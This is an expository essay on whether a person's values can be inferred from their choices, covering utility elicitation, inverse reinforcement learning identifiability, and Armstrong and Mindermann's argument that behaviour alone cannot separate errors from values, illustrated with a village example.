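Savage also has to assume that an outcome is worth the same whichever state it occurs in. Without that assumption, choices reveal only probabilities multiplied by utilities. Suppose the villager is deciding how much to spend on a firebreak. If they think a fire has a 10% chance and give the forest a weight of 3, the expected loss is 0.3. A 5% chance and a weight of 6 give the same expected loss. The observer could try to measure the probability separately by offering a bet that pays out if there is a fire. This works if the prize is worth the same to the villager whether or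 not there is a fire. If they would need the money more after losing the forest, the observer will overestimate how likely they think a fire is.

### Eliciting weights by trade-off questions

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* showed analysts how to use utility theory with clients. In their approach, multi-attribute utility theory, the analyst starts with a list of the things the client cares about, then tests whether the client's preferences are simple enough to describe with a few numbers.

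One condition is utility independence. A group of latents has it if the villager's preferences among gambles on those latents stay the same whatever fixed values the others take. If every group has it, g must be either a weighted sum or a particular product,

1 + Ku = (1 + K·k_H·h)(1 + K·k_F·f)(1 + K·k_P·p),

where h, f and p are 1 or 0 according to whether the neighbours are healthy, the forest stands and people keep their promises. Each k is the utility of having that good alone, and K measures how the goods interact. If the three k's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, they add up to only 0.8, and the other 0.2 comes from having several goods together. In that case K is about 0.99.

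A weighted sum requires a stronger condition, additive independence, which means that only the separate chances of each good matter to the villager. To test it, the analyst can offer two coin tosses with promises held fixed. The first gives both health and the forest on heads and neither on tails. The second gives health alone on heads and the forest alone on tails. Each toss offers a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of the forest, so if g is a weighted sum, the villager must be indifferent between them. Someone who especially wants to avoid losing both will prefer the second toss, which guarantees one of them, and no set of weights can describe that person's preferences.

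If the villager passes every such test, two questions are enough to find the weights. The analyst first asks what chance of healthy neighbours would be as good as a forest for certain, and the villager, whose weights are 5, 3 and 1, says 60%. The analyst then asks what chance of a forest would be as good as promises kept for certain, and the villager says one in three. Those answers give the ratio 5 : 3 : 1. The analyst can check them by asking what chance of healthy neighbours would be as good as promises kept for certain, which should be a third of 60%, or 20%. If the villager says 40%, either g is not a weighted sum or one of the answers was wrong.

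So g has six free numbers if we assume nothing about its form, three if every group of latents is utility independent, and two if g is a weighted sum. Knowing the variables makes this reduction possible, because we can't test the independence conditions without knowing which latents they concern. But the conditions may still fail. They can also hold for one description of the latents and fail for another, as happened when we described the village by whether two facts differ.

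Weights also depend on the ranges of the latents. A weight of 3 on the forest is the value of going from no forest to a whole one. If the only decision is whether to fell a tenth of the forest, and value is proportional to area, the relevant weight is 0.3. "Health matters more than the forest" therefore doesn't mean much until we know how much of each is at stake.

### Weights and noise

People often answer the same question differently on different days. Discrete-choice models, which economists use to study things like commuting and shopping, allow for this by adding a random shock to the utility of each option. If the shocks follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing A over B is

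1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))/τ)),

where τ is the scale of the noise. Utility appears in this formula only as a difference divided by τ. If we double all the weights and also double the noise, every choice probability stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), which uses this model for sequences of decisions, simply sets τ to 1 and absorbs the scale into the reward.

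A villager with weights of 5, 3 and 1 and a noise scale of 2 chooses health alone over the forest alone 73% of the time, and so does a villager with weights of 10, 6 and 2 and a noise scale of 4. The ratio 5 : 3 : 1 is the same for both, so an observer who wants to help just one villager doesn't need to know which set of weights is right. If someone else chooses health over the forest 88% of the time, they may care twice as much about the difference, or they may choose with half the noise. Anyone who wants to add up the villagers' utilities needs to know which. The observer can rely on even the ratio only if the noise is equally large in every question, and a villager's choices might well be noisier about forests than about sick neighbours.

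Noisy comparisons can also carry more information than perfect ones, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Without noise, a villager with weights of 5, 3 and 1 would choose health over the forest every time, and so would one with weights of 6, 2 and 1. With a noise scale of 2, the first chooses health 73% of the time and the second 88%, which shows how far apart the two outcomes are for each villager. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on knowing the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited repetitions of each choice.

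It's also unclear what the noise is. Economists usually treat the shocks as real parts of the chooser's utility that the observer can't see. Many machine-learning researchers instead suppose that the agent gets a bonus for varying its actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models, suitably scaled, predict identical behaviour. On the economists' account, a villager who picks the forest today wants it more today. On the other account, they may just be varying what they do. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell which account is right, even though the two imply quite different things about what the villager values.

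### Latents that choices leave out

Some weights have no effect on behaviour. Wentworth's example in *The Pointers Problem* is the happiness of people he will never meet. Nothing he does affects it, so he would act the same whether his weight on it were zero, enormous or negative.

An observer can fill the gap by assuming that the villager gives everyone's happiness equal weight. Choices that affect the neighbours would then also reveal the weight on strangers. But that is a substantial assumption about g, and plenty of people care more about their neighbours than about strangers.

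A more common difficulty is that choices depend on the villager's estimate of a latent variable rather than its true value. Suppose the neighbours will be healthy if the forest goes and sick if it stays, but the villager thinks the chance of good health is 60% if it goes and 40% if it stays. With a weight of 5 on the neighbours' health and 3 on the forest, losing the forest has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 = 3 and keeping it has 0.4 × 5 + 3 = 5, so the villager keeps the forest. An observer who knows the true effect on health, and assumes that the villager knows it too, will wrongly conclude that the villager cares more about the forest than about the neighbours.

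To avoid this mistake, the observer needs to know the villager's beliefs. Savage's method of offering bets works for beliefs about floods and fires, but a bet on whether a friend was secretly unhappy can't be settled if nobody will ever find out.

### Rewards over time

Most of what people do is part of a longer course of action, which raises a further problem. In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states by taking actions and receives a numerical reward at each step. It tries to maximise the total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward function from the agent's policy. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as similar in spirit to revealed preference.

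If the agent acts optimally, an observer learns very little from the policy, since a constant reward makes every policy optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) therefore studies agents who choose with the kind of noise described above, and assumes the observer knows its scale. With n states and k actions, a reward that can depend on both has nk unknown numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) numbers, which leaves one undetermined for each state.

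The free numbers correspond to a change called potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state, and replace the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)],

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and E the average over what might happen. The agent collects Φ for the state they are in and pays γΦ for the state they move to. One step later they collect Φ for that state, and after discounting this exactly cancels the payment. Over the whole future the shaping adds only Φ of the starting state, which the agent can no longer affect, so the policy doesn't change.

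For example, suppose a villager's land is either forest or bare ground. Each year they can keep or fell a forest, or plant or leave bare ground, and γ is 0.9. These three rewards differ only by potential shaping:

| Action | Values the forest | Likes felling | Likes planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the forest | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Fell the forest | 1 | 11 | −9 |
| Plant bare ground | 0 | −9 | 9 |
| Leave the ground bare | 0 | 0 | 0 |

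If the villager acts optimally afterwards, keeping the forest beats felling it by 0.9 in total discounted reward in all three columns, and planting beats leaving the ground bare by 0.9. If the villager's choices are noisy, the gaps change but still match across the columns. So all three villagers behave identically, even though one is happy for every year the forest stands, another gets a lot out of felling trees and hates planting them, and the third loves planting and gets nothing from the forest itself.

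Econometricians often deal with the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the cost of doing so is part of the model. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can represent. That seems right for prediction, but an anchor can be a strong claim about what someone values. In the village, setting the reward for leaving things as they are to zero gives the last column of the table, where a standing forest is worth nothing in itself.

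Skalse and colleagues show that for most kinds of data, the ambiguity doesn't affect which policy is best in the environment where the data came from. It starts to matter when the environment changes. Suppose a blight kills all new saplings. A villager who values the forest now has no reason to plant, while one who likes planting will still do it every year. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows more generally that a reward on states and actions must be known up to a constant to carry over to new environments, and that knowing it up to potential shaping isn't enough.

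The change of environment can provide the missing evidence. Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent act on the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, identifies the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues turn "sufficiently different" into a condition on the rank of a matrix, which is easy to check if we know how actions affect the state. Both results assume that the reward stays the same, so an observer who watched the villager before and after the blight would have to assume that the blight hadn't changed the villager's values.

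### When only the state matters

Only the first column of the table gives a reward that depends on the state of the land and not on the villager's action. If we know the villager's reward is of this kind, we can rule out the other two columns and every other reward that shaping could produce, except for shifts by a constant. Shaping keeps the reward independent of the action only if Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] is the same for every action in a given state. In each state, one action leads to forest and the other to bare ground, so Φ must have the same value for forest and bare ground.

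Cao and colleagues give the general condition. Call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same starting state, by taking different actions. If actions have certain results, a reward that depends only on states can be identified up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. (They prove a similar result for uncertain actions.)

Three yes/no latents make eight states. Suppose that each year the villager can change any one of the latents or do nothing. With four actions in each state, a reward on states and actions has 32 unknown numbers. The policy supplies 24 constraints, so eight numbers remain free. If the reward depends only on the state, there are only eight unknowns. From any state the villager can stay put or change one latent, and a series of such changes can reach all eight states. An observer who watched for long enough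 could then recover the value of all eight outcomes up to a constant, or up to a positive affine transformation if the scale of the noise was unknown. The observer wouldn't need to assume that g is a weighted sum or that health is good.

In this case, restricting the inputs helps to fix the function. It also makes the theory testable, because eight unknowns have to account for 24 measurements, which is impossible for most policies. Without the restriction, the theory fits any policy that gives every action some chance. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes, one reward that always works is the logarithm of the probability of each action, which amounts to explaining what the villager does by saying that they like doing it.

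The links can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose the state also includes the season, and winter turns to spring whatever the villager does. No winter state is then linked to any spring state. We could add a constant c to the reward for every winter and subtract c/γ from the reward for every spring without changing the villager's behaviour, so we can't tell from that behaviour whether the villager loves winter or dreads it. Rolland and colleagues prove that if any part of the state depends only on its own past, like the seasons or the weather, then no number of experts is enough to identify an unrestricted reward, even up to a constant. The happiness of people one will never meet can be another such variable. Knowing the relevant variables helps here too, because if we already know that the villager doesn't care about the season, we can rule out rewards that depend on it. More generally, Rolland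 and colleagues show that a reward is easier to identify if we know it is a weighted sum of given features, and that it gets easier with fewer features.

The assumption that only the state matters doesn't hold for everyone. Many people think it is worse to break a promise themselves than for a promise to go unkept somewhere in the village. We could try to account for this by adding the villager's latest action to the state, but that would leave eight numbers free again. The eight states would become 32, and each could follow from only one condition of the village, because undoing the latest action shows what the village was like before. States would then be linked only if they resulted from the same earlier condition, so they would fall into eight separate groups.

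## If a person chooses imperfectly, can their errors be told apart from their values?

People put things off, forget what they meant to do, and stick with habits they would like to drop. Most methods for inferring preferences from behaviour don't model these errors. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two main families of methods, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. Both assume that people maximise expected reward, apart from random shocks.

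Systematic errors, unlike random ones, don't average out over repeated choices. Suppose a villager wants to plant trees but procrastinates, and plants in only 12% of the years when they could. An observer who treats each year as a separate noisy choice, with a noise scale of 2, will conclude that the villager prefers bare ground by about 4 units of utility, and will become more confident in this mistake as more years of data come in.

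Practice removes some errors, but the choices that remain still reveal only part of what a person values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent whose average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero as it learns. In general, an observer can infer only which action such an agent prefers in each state, not how much worse it considers the others.

An observer who doesn't know how a person goes wrong has to infer both what the person values and how those values turn into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

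### Planners and rewards

In their setup, a reward function R gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1, and a policy π picks one action in each state. The planner p connects them. It takes a reward function and returns a policy:

p(R) = π.

The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for any reward function, while a procrastinator's planner returns one that keeps delaying. A planner p and reward function R are compatible with a policy if p(R) equals that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so observing more behaviour can't help.

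Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can return the same policy whatever reward function it receives. The policy alone therefore rules out no reward function.

An invented example shows how this affects the evidence. The villager's land is either forest or bare ground, and two actions are possible in each state, so there are four possible policies. The villager either loves forests or hates them. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each of these two rewards, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 planners. We then learn that the villager fells any forest and never replants. Four of the 16 planners assign this policy to love of forests, and four assign it to hatred of forests. If we thought all the planners equally likely whatever the villager's values, learning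 the policy doesn't change the odds that the villager loves forests.

To tell a person's errors apart from their values, we need to consider some planners (ways of turning values into choices) more likely than others. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that facts about what is the case don't imply what ought to be the case without a further assumption.

New environments don't solve the problem either. When we knew the villager chose well, a blight that killed all saplings could show whether they valued the forest or liked planting. But if we don't know how the villager makes choices, one who keeps planting after the blight may like planting, or may want a forest and not understand that the saplings will die.

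A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, gives a more everyday example. Someone who drinks coffee every morning might really want to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. Most people would accept that this person could be making a mistake. But someone might also claim that a person who has never tried heroin really wants it and is making a mistake by abstaining, because after trying it they would act as if they wanted it. Each claim can fit all of the person's behaviour.

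The economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue in *Choices, situations, and happiness* that choices alone can never reveal which situations make people better off, even if the data are unlimited and people choose perfectly rationally. For example, a person may be happier with no cake in the house, but what they choose once the cake is there doesn't show this.

### How much a helper can lose

If the observer can't learn the reward function, a helper might still look for a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. The regret of a policy is how far its expected total reward falls short of the best possible:

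Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R),

where V(π, R) is the expected total reward of policy π under R, and V*(R) is the highest value any policy achieves.

Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be faulty. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. If the robot knows nothing about how its sensor fails, it can't rule out that the shower reading is correct and the reading for baking cakes is faulty. An unknown planner causes the same problem as an unknown fault, because each affects how the true reward is reflected in the data.

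The bound is that for every policy π,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Even the most careful policy risks at least half of the worst regret that any policy could incur. To prove this, take the reward function R for which the best and worst policies differ most in expected reward, and call that difference D. Under −R, these two policies swap places. Whatever the helper does, its regret under R and its regret under −R add up to D, so one of them must be at least D/2.

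If the villager's weights are 5 for health, 3 for the forest and 1 for promises, the best village scores 9 and the worst scores 0. A helper who provides only health then falls 4 short. If the villager's true utility is the exact negative, the same helper falls 5 short. Tossing a coin between the best village and the worst has an expected shortfall of 4.5 in both cases, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected shortfall. A helper who guesses the sign and gets it wrong falls 9 short.

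*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar theorem about the share of attainable value that a policy loses. In the simplest case, there are two states, and the true reward is for being in one of them. If nobody knows which, the best policy alternates between them and loses half of the attainable value, whichever one is rewarded.

These are worst cases. Almost everyone would agree that a villager is unlikely to want sick neighbours, and a helper who acts on that belief can expect to do much better than a coin toss. But the first theorem implies that the belief can't have come from the villager's policy alone.

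### Degenerate explanations

A theorem that allows every possible planner isn't very surprising. Armstrong and Mindermann's more important claim is that the problem remains even if we prefer simple explanations. They start with three strange pairs that are compatible with any policy π:

- The villager wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner returns π whatever the reward.
- The villager likes doing exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for the action that π picks and 0 for any other, and a greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
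- The villager dislikes doing exactly what they do. The reward is −1 for the action that π picks and 0 for any other, and an anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The last of these is a double negative of the one before it, and we can do the same to any pair. Define the planner −p by

−p(R) = p(−R).

Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), the original policy. If a villager loves the forest and looks after it with ordinary human clumsiness, their behavior fits equally well with hating the forest and, at every decision, failing to act on that hatred in exactly the way that produces the same action.

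These explanations predict the same behaviour but would lead a helper to do very different things. With a zero reward, any action is as good as any other. With a reward for doing what the villager did, the helper should keep the villager's habits going, including the mistakes. With the sign flipped, the helper should cut down the forest as quickly as possible.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

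Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they can usually choose among them using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object.

We can get the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, which takes one short instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. We can also build each of the three strange pairs from the policy by adding a few short instructions. Suppose the shortest program for the villager's policy is a million bits long and the added instructions never take more than 100 bits. Then every compatible pair takes at least 999,900 bits to specify, and each strange pair takes at most 1,000,100. The strange pairs are therefore among the simplest compatible pairs.

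A short instruction is also enough to flip the sign of a pair or flip it back, so the true pair and its negative have nearly the same length. It isn't clear which should be shorter, since engineers write programs that minimise costs as well as programs that maximise benefits, and the first kind is no longer than the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language in which the instructions are short. But a pair close to the minimum length can still be far less probable than one that is slightly shorter. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. If the true pair took 999,950 bits and the strange pairs all took more than a million, the prior would overwhelmingly favour the true pair. To show that one of the strange pairs is the most probable under the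 prior, we also need to know that the true pair is longer.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that including running time in the measure of simplicity doesn't help. The planner that ignores rewards takes no longer than the policy itself. The greedy planner seems slow because it has to check every action against the policy, but it can skip the unnecessary checks if it can read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of just the planner or just the reward also fails, because each strange pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex fails too, because we can use one strange explanation for some states and another for the rest.

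### Is the true pair more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it matches human judgements about what is rational. They conjecture that the complexity of a reasonable pair is well above the minimum, but they do not prove this, and they describe their arguments as mostly qualitative.

One argument is that human biases contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how large this effect is for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. More generally, it has to specify how far the person's behaviour falls short of the best in every state. This bias function is trivial for the three strange pairs, because the shortfall is zero everywhere for two and the same at every step for the third.

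People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which common answers conflict with expected-utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So a reasonable way to separate a person's values from their errors depends partly on who is judging and what they have recently heard. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a general method of separating preferences from errors without finding one.

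*Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does. That is true, but the pair doesn't necessarily take more bits to write down. For example, the number 2^1000 has a very short description, from which one can also work out its first digit, its last digit and its square root. The argument depends on how many bits we would have to add to the shortest program for the villager's behaviour to get the villager's biases as well. It fails if that number is close to zero. If the number is 10,000, the reasonable pair is about 10,000 bits longer than the strange ones, and a simplicity prior has no chance of finding it.

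A reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, identified this gap in an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). The reviewer objected that the draft simply assumed that the bias function was complex even given the policy, and that it needed the extra complexity to exceed five times a constant that might itself be large. The reviewer found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. The published version omits the theorem that relied on this assumption and labels the claim a conjecture.

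The same reviewer thought the no-free-lunch theorem added little to the one by Everitt and colleagues, since an unknown planner plays the same role as an unknown corruption of the reward. That criticism seems fair, and it led the reviewer to recommend emphasising the simplicity result. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiment on humans. This doesn't affect the proofs, but it is a reasonable criticism of the conjecture, which depends on what humans are like.

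### The choice of language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann give the extreme case of a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes a very long program, so Occam's razor leads to the right answer.

The measures of complexity given by any two languages differ by at most a constant, which can be arbitrarily large depending on the languages. This usually matters less as data accumulate, because the constant stays fixed while wrong theories keep making errors. Here the observer already has all the data, and the rival pairs fit it without error, so the choice of language can permanently determine the result.

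Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their theorems to languages with short programs for basic operations, such as taking a maximum, applying a function and changing a sign. All ordinary programming languages meet this condition, but the rigged language doesn't. Someone could still argue for a language with a short word for "mistake" in roughly the human sense. But choosing that language because it classifies mistakes correctly would add a normative assumption, which is a claim about what counts as rational or valued that observation can't supply.

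### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the case for the conjecture fails and that Occam's razor might be enough. The true pair may be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour. A person's behaviour comes from a brain, and perhaps the shortest program that behaves like the villager works by representing the villager's values and planning with them. Each strange pair has to include the villager's policy, and the shortest way to specify that policy would then be to write down the true pair and apply one half to the other. The strange pairs would therefore be slightly longer than the true one. Kokotajlo calls this the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. It is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove about the three strange pairs.

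He also thought that their argument proved too much, since it would also apply to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by initial conditions and laws. One could instead propose an empty initial state and a law that specifies the whole of history, or an initial state that contains the whole of history and laws that do nothing. These correspond to the strange pairs, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor can't be used to find the laws of physics.

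Armstrong replied by comparing the pairs to compressed files. A strange pair unpacks into only the behaviour, while the true pair unpacks into the behaviour and a detailed account of the person's biases. If that account is even partly independent of the behaviour, the true pair's file has to be larger. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes the point in dispute, because under his hypothesis we could derive the account from the shortest program for the behaviour. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but thought that if there were a simple way to get from behaviour to biases, someone would probably have found it.

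That is fairly weak evidence. Kokotajlo's approach is to find the shortest program that produces the behaviour and look at its parts. No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so it isn't surprising that psychologists haven't done it. Kokotajlo seems to be right that the conjecture is open.

The sign flip is a more serious problem for him. Even if the true pair is the simplest one, its negative is at most slightly longer. Kokotajlo replied that this would make Occam's razor useless everywhere, since any theory has an equivalent version with two cancelling negations. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why physicists don't need to worry about such equivalents. In its example, invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. We can't refute this theory by observation, but we would lose nothing by using it to make predictions. But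 if two theories of a person's preferences make identical predictions, a helper who chooses the wrong one may do enormous harm.

Armstrong also argued that dividing behaviour into a planner and a reward isn't a discovery about nature the way a physical law is. *preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly argues that we take this view of people to work out what they want so that we can satisfy it, not to predict them better. Another participant in the exchange with Kokotajlo would have been astonished to find that humans have a reward in their heads that drives what they do.

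Kokotajlo himself suspects that Occam's razor isn't enough. He expects the simplest program for a person's behaviour to have many components, with no clear division into planner and reward. People would then have to debate which components an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on. This seems to be the best reason to doubt that simplicity can separate a person's errors from their values. It doesn't depend on the conjecture, because we could have the shortest program and still not know which part of it to call the person's values.

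People probably rely partly on simplicity when they judge each other. In Kokotajlo's example, a person says they care about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously, and picks ineffective charities. We could suppose that they do care and add a separate excuse for each fact, or that they want to look caring. Many of us would choose the second explanation, partly because it is simpler. But in both cases we already assume that the person pursues recognisable human goals fairly competently.

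### When the reward must depend on known latents

So far, the reward could be any function of states and actions. Suppose we know that the villager cares only about health, the forest and promises, and that we can tell the values of these latents in every state. Then the reward must have the form g(L(s)), where L(s) is the values of the latents in state s. Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss this restriction, but their proofs are short enough to rework for it.

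The first theorem still holds when only some reward functions are permitted. One planner returns the observed policy whatever the reward function is, so any permitted reward still fits any policy. In the invented case with 16 planners, both rewards already depended only on whether the forest stood, and the villager's behaviour was not evidence for one over the other.

The explanation with zero reward also remains possible, because a constant is a function of any latents. We could exclude it by requiring the villager to care at least a little about each of the three. But then we can keep the planner that ignores rewards and give the villager weights of 1, 1 and 1. This adds only a few bits, and weights of 5, 3 and 1 would add only slightly more.

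The sign flip also remains possible, because −g depends on the same latents as g. The regret bound still applies, because the proof by Everitt and colleagues requires only that the set of possible rewards contain the mirror image of each one, and the set of permitted rewards does. A helper who knows the three latents still can't guarantee a regret below half of the worst possible, but is free to change anything that doesn't affect those latents.

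Requiring the reward to depend only on the latent variables usually rules out the explanation that the person is rewarded for whatever they did, along with the equivalent explanation that negates both the planner and the reward. Suppose a villager fells the forest whenever it stands and replants whenever the ground is bare. Without the restriction, a greedy planner fits this behavior if the reward is for felling in the first state and planting in the second. If the reward can depend only on whether the forest stands after the action, no greedy planner fits, because a villager who likes standing forests would not fell one and a villager who likes bare ground would not plant. The greedy explanation becomes possible again if one of the latent variables records whether the villager acted as usual, as it might for someone who values tradition for its own sake.

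Knowing the latents doesn't let Occam's razor pick out the true pair either. The true pair becomes easier to describe, since a program no longer has to define a forest or a promise. But a program for the villager's behaviour can use the same concepts, so the strange pairs built from that behaviour become shorter too. The planner that ignores rewards, paired with zero reward or some simple weights, is still close to the minimum length.

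Finally, suppose we also know that all three latents are good. This rules out the sign flip, so the helper can safely choose any village that is better in one respect and worse in none. But the goods may compete. Suppose the helper must choose between health alone and the forest with kept promises, and knows only that the three weights are zero or more and add up to 9. Choosing health has a regret of 9 if the villager puts no weight on it, and so does choosing the forest and promises if the villager cares only about health. The safest policy is again to toss a coin, which has a worst-case expected regret of 4.5.

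## What added assumptions or evidence could separate errors from values?

People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions, since behaviour alone couldn't have taught them what to call a mistake. An observer could build assumptions like these into the inference, and could also look for evidence that behaviour doesn't contain, for example by asking the person.

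### Assuming that people are roughly rational

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes Boltzmann rationality, which applies the earlier formula for noisy choice to the total future reward each action leads to, so better actions are more likely. This rules out two of the strange explanations of a villager's behaviour, because a villager whose reward function was the negative of the true one would mostly take the worst actions, and one who wanted nothing would choose at random.

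The assumption doesn't rule out a villager who just likes doing whatever they do, but knowing the latents usually does, so it helps to have both. If we know that g is a weighted sum of the three latents, we can ask whether the villager would rather have each good or not, other things equal, and repeat each question until the noise averages out. The answers to these three questions give the signs of all three weights and leave only 12 of the 40,320 possible rankings.

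The Boltzmann formula is surely wrong in detail, but this may not matter much. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which wrong models of behaviour still lead to the right conclusions. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer a reward function with the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and, in each state, takes the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. An observer who assumes perfect rationality has no such guarantee if that assumption is even slightly wrong.

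The villager who wants trees but plants in only 12% of years breaks this condition, because the best action, planting, isn't the most common one. Random slips usually satisfy it, while strong systematic errors often don't. A helper may also need to know how the villager ranks the other policies, in case the best one is impossible. To get the whole ranking right, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong only about the amount of noise.

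### How much a slightly wrong model can cost

These results treat two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so they don't distinguish small errors from large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. To compute it, we remove every difference that can't affect the ranking, scale both reward functions to length one, and take half the distance between the results. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the scaled reward functions, which is a very large error.

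| What the observer gets slightly wrong | Guarantee on the error in the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| The amount of noise | No error |
| The person's policy | None below 1 |
| The discount factor | None below 0.5 |
| How actions affect the world | None below 0.5 |

The results in the last three rows hold no matter how small the observer's mistake is. The policy result applies to every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality. The other two apply to nearly every model in use.

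The result about the policy depends on people who are nearly indifferent. One villager might like forests very slightly and keep them 50.1% of the time, while another dislikes them very slightly and keeps them 49.9% of the time. An observer who misjudges the policy by 0.2 percentage points will confuse the two, even though their values are opposite. This seems tolerable in practice, because the observer would have to make a much larger mistake to get a strong preference backwards.

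The result about discounting is more worrying. Suppose a villager gets a reward of 1 for each year that begins with a standing forest, always keeps or replants it, and has a discount factor of 0.9. The observer assumes 0.91. One reward function that fits the villager's behaviour under that assumption gives 19 for keeping a forest, 201 for felling it, −182 for planting, and 0 for leaving the ground bare. With a discount factor of 0.91, keeping the forest for ever is worth 19/0.09, or about 211, which is more than felling it is worth. With the villager's real discount factor, keeping it is worth 190, which is less than the 201 for felling it, so a helper who used the inferred reward with that factor would fell the forest.

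A wrong model of the world causes similar trouble. If the observer thinks a sapling has a 50% chance of surviving, they could add a reward of 1,000 for each sapling that lives and −1,000 for each that dies without changing the expected reward of planting. But if the real chance is 51%, these additions raise the reward of planting a sapling by an average of 20, even if the villager doesn't value trees.

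Nobody would guess these reward functions, so restricting which reward functions are considered might exclude them. In their first paper, Skalse and Abate found that such a restriction changes little about which wrong models are safe, but that some of the negative results might no longer hold. In their second, they add that the restriction must not exclude the true reward function, which isn't easy to ensure.

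Knowing the latents gives us such a restriction. If we know that the villager's reward depends only on whether the forest stands, it can't include a reward of 201 for felling it. A villager who always keeps or replants the forest must then like forests, whether the discount factor is 0.9 or 0.91. An observer with the wrong discount factor will still misjudge trade-offs between goods that arrive at different times. If a forest takes 20 years to grow, an observer who assumes 0.91 when the true factor is 0.9 will underestimate the forest's weight by about 20% compared with that of an immediate good. But this error shrinks as the estimate of the discount factor improves.

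*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers both this problem and the ambiguity that remains even when the model of behaviour is right.

### Modelling known biases

If we know how people tend to go wrong, we can build those errors into the model we use to infer their values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Unlike ordinary discounting, this can make people change their minds as time passes. They may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but then take the $100 on day 30.

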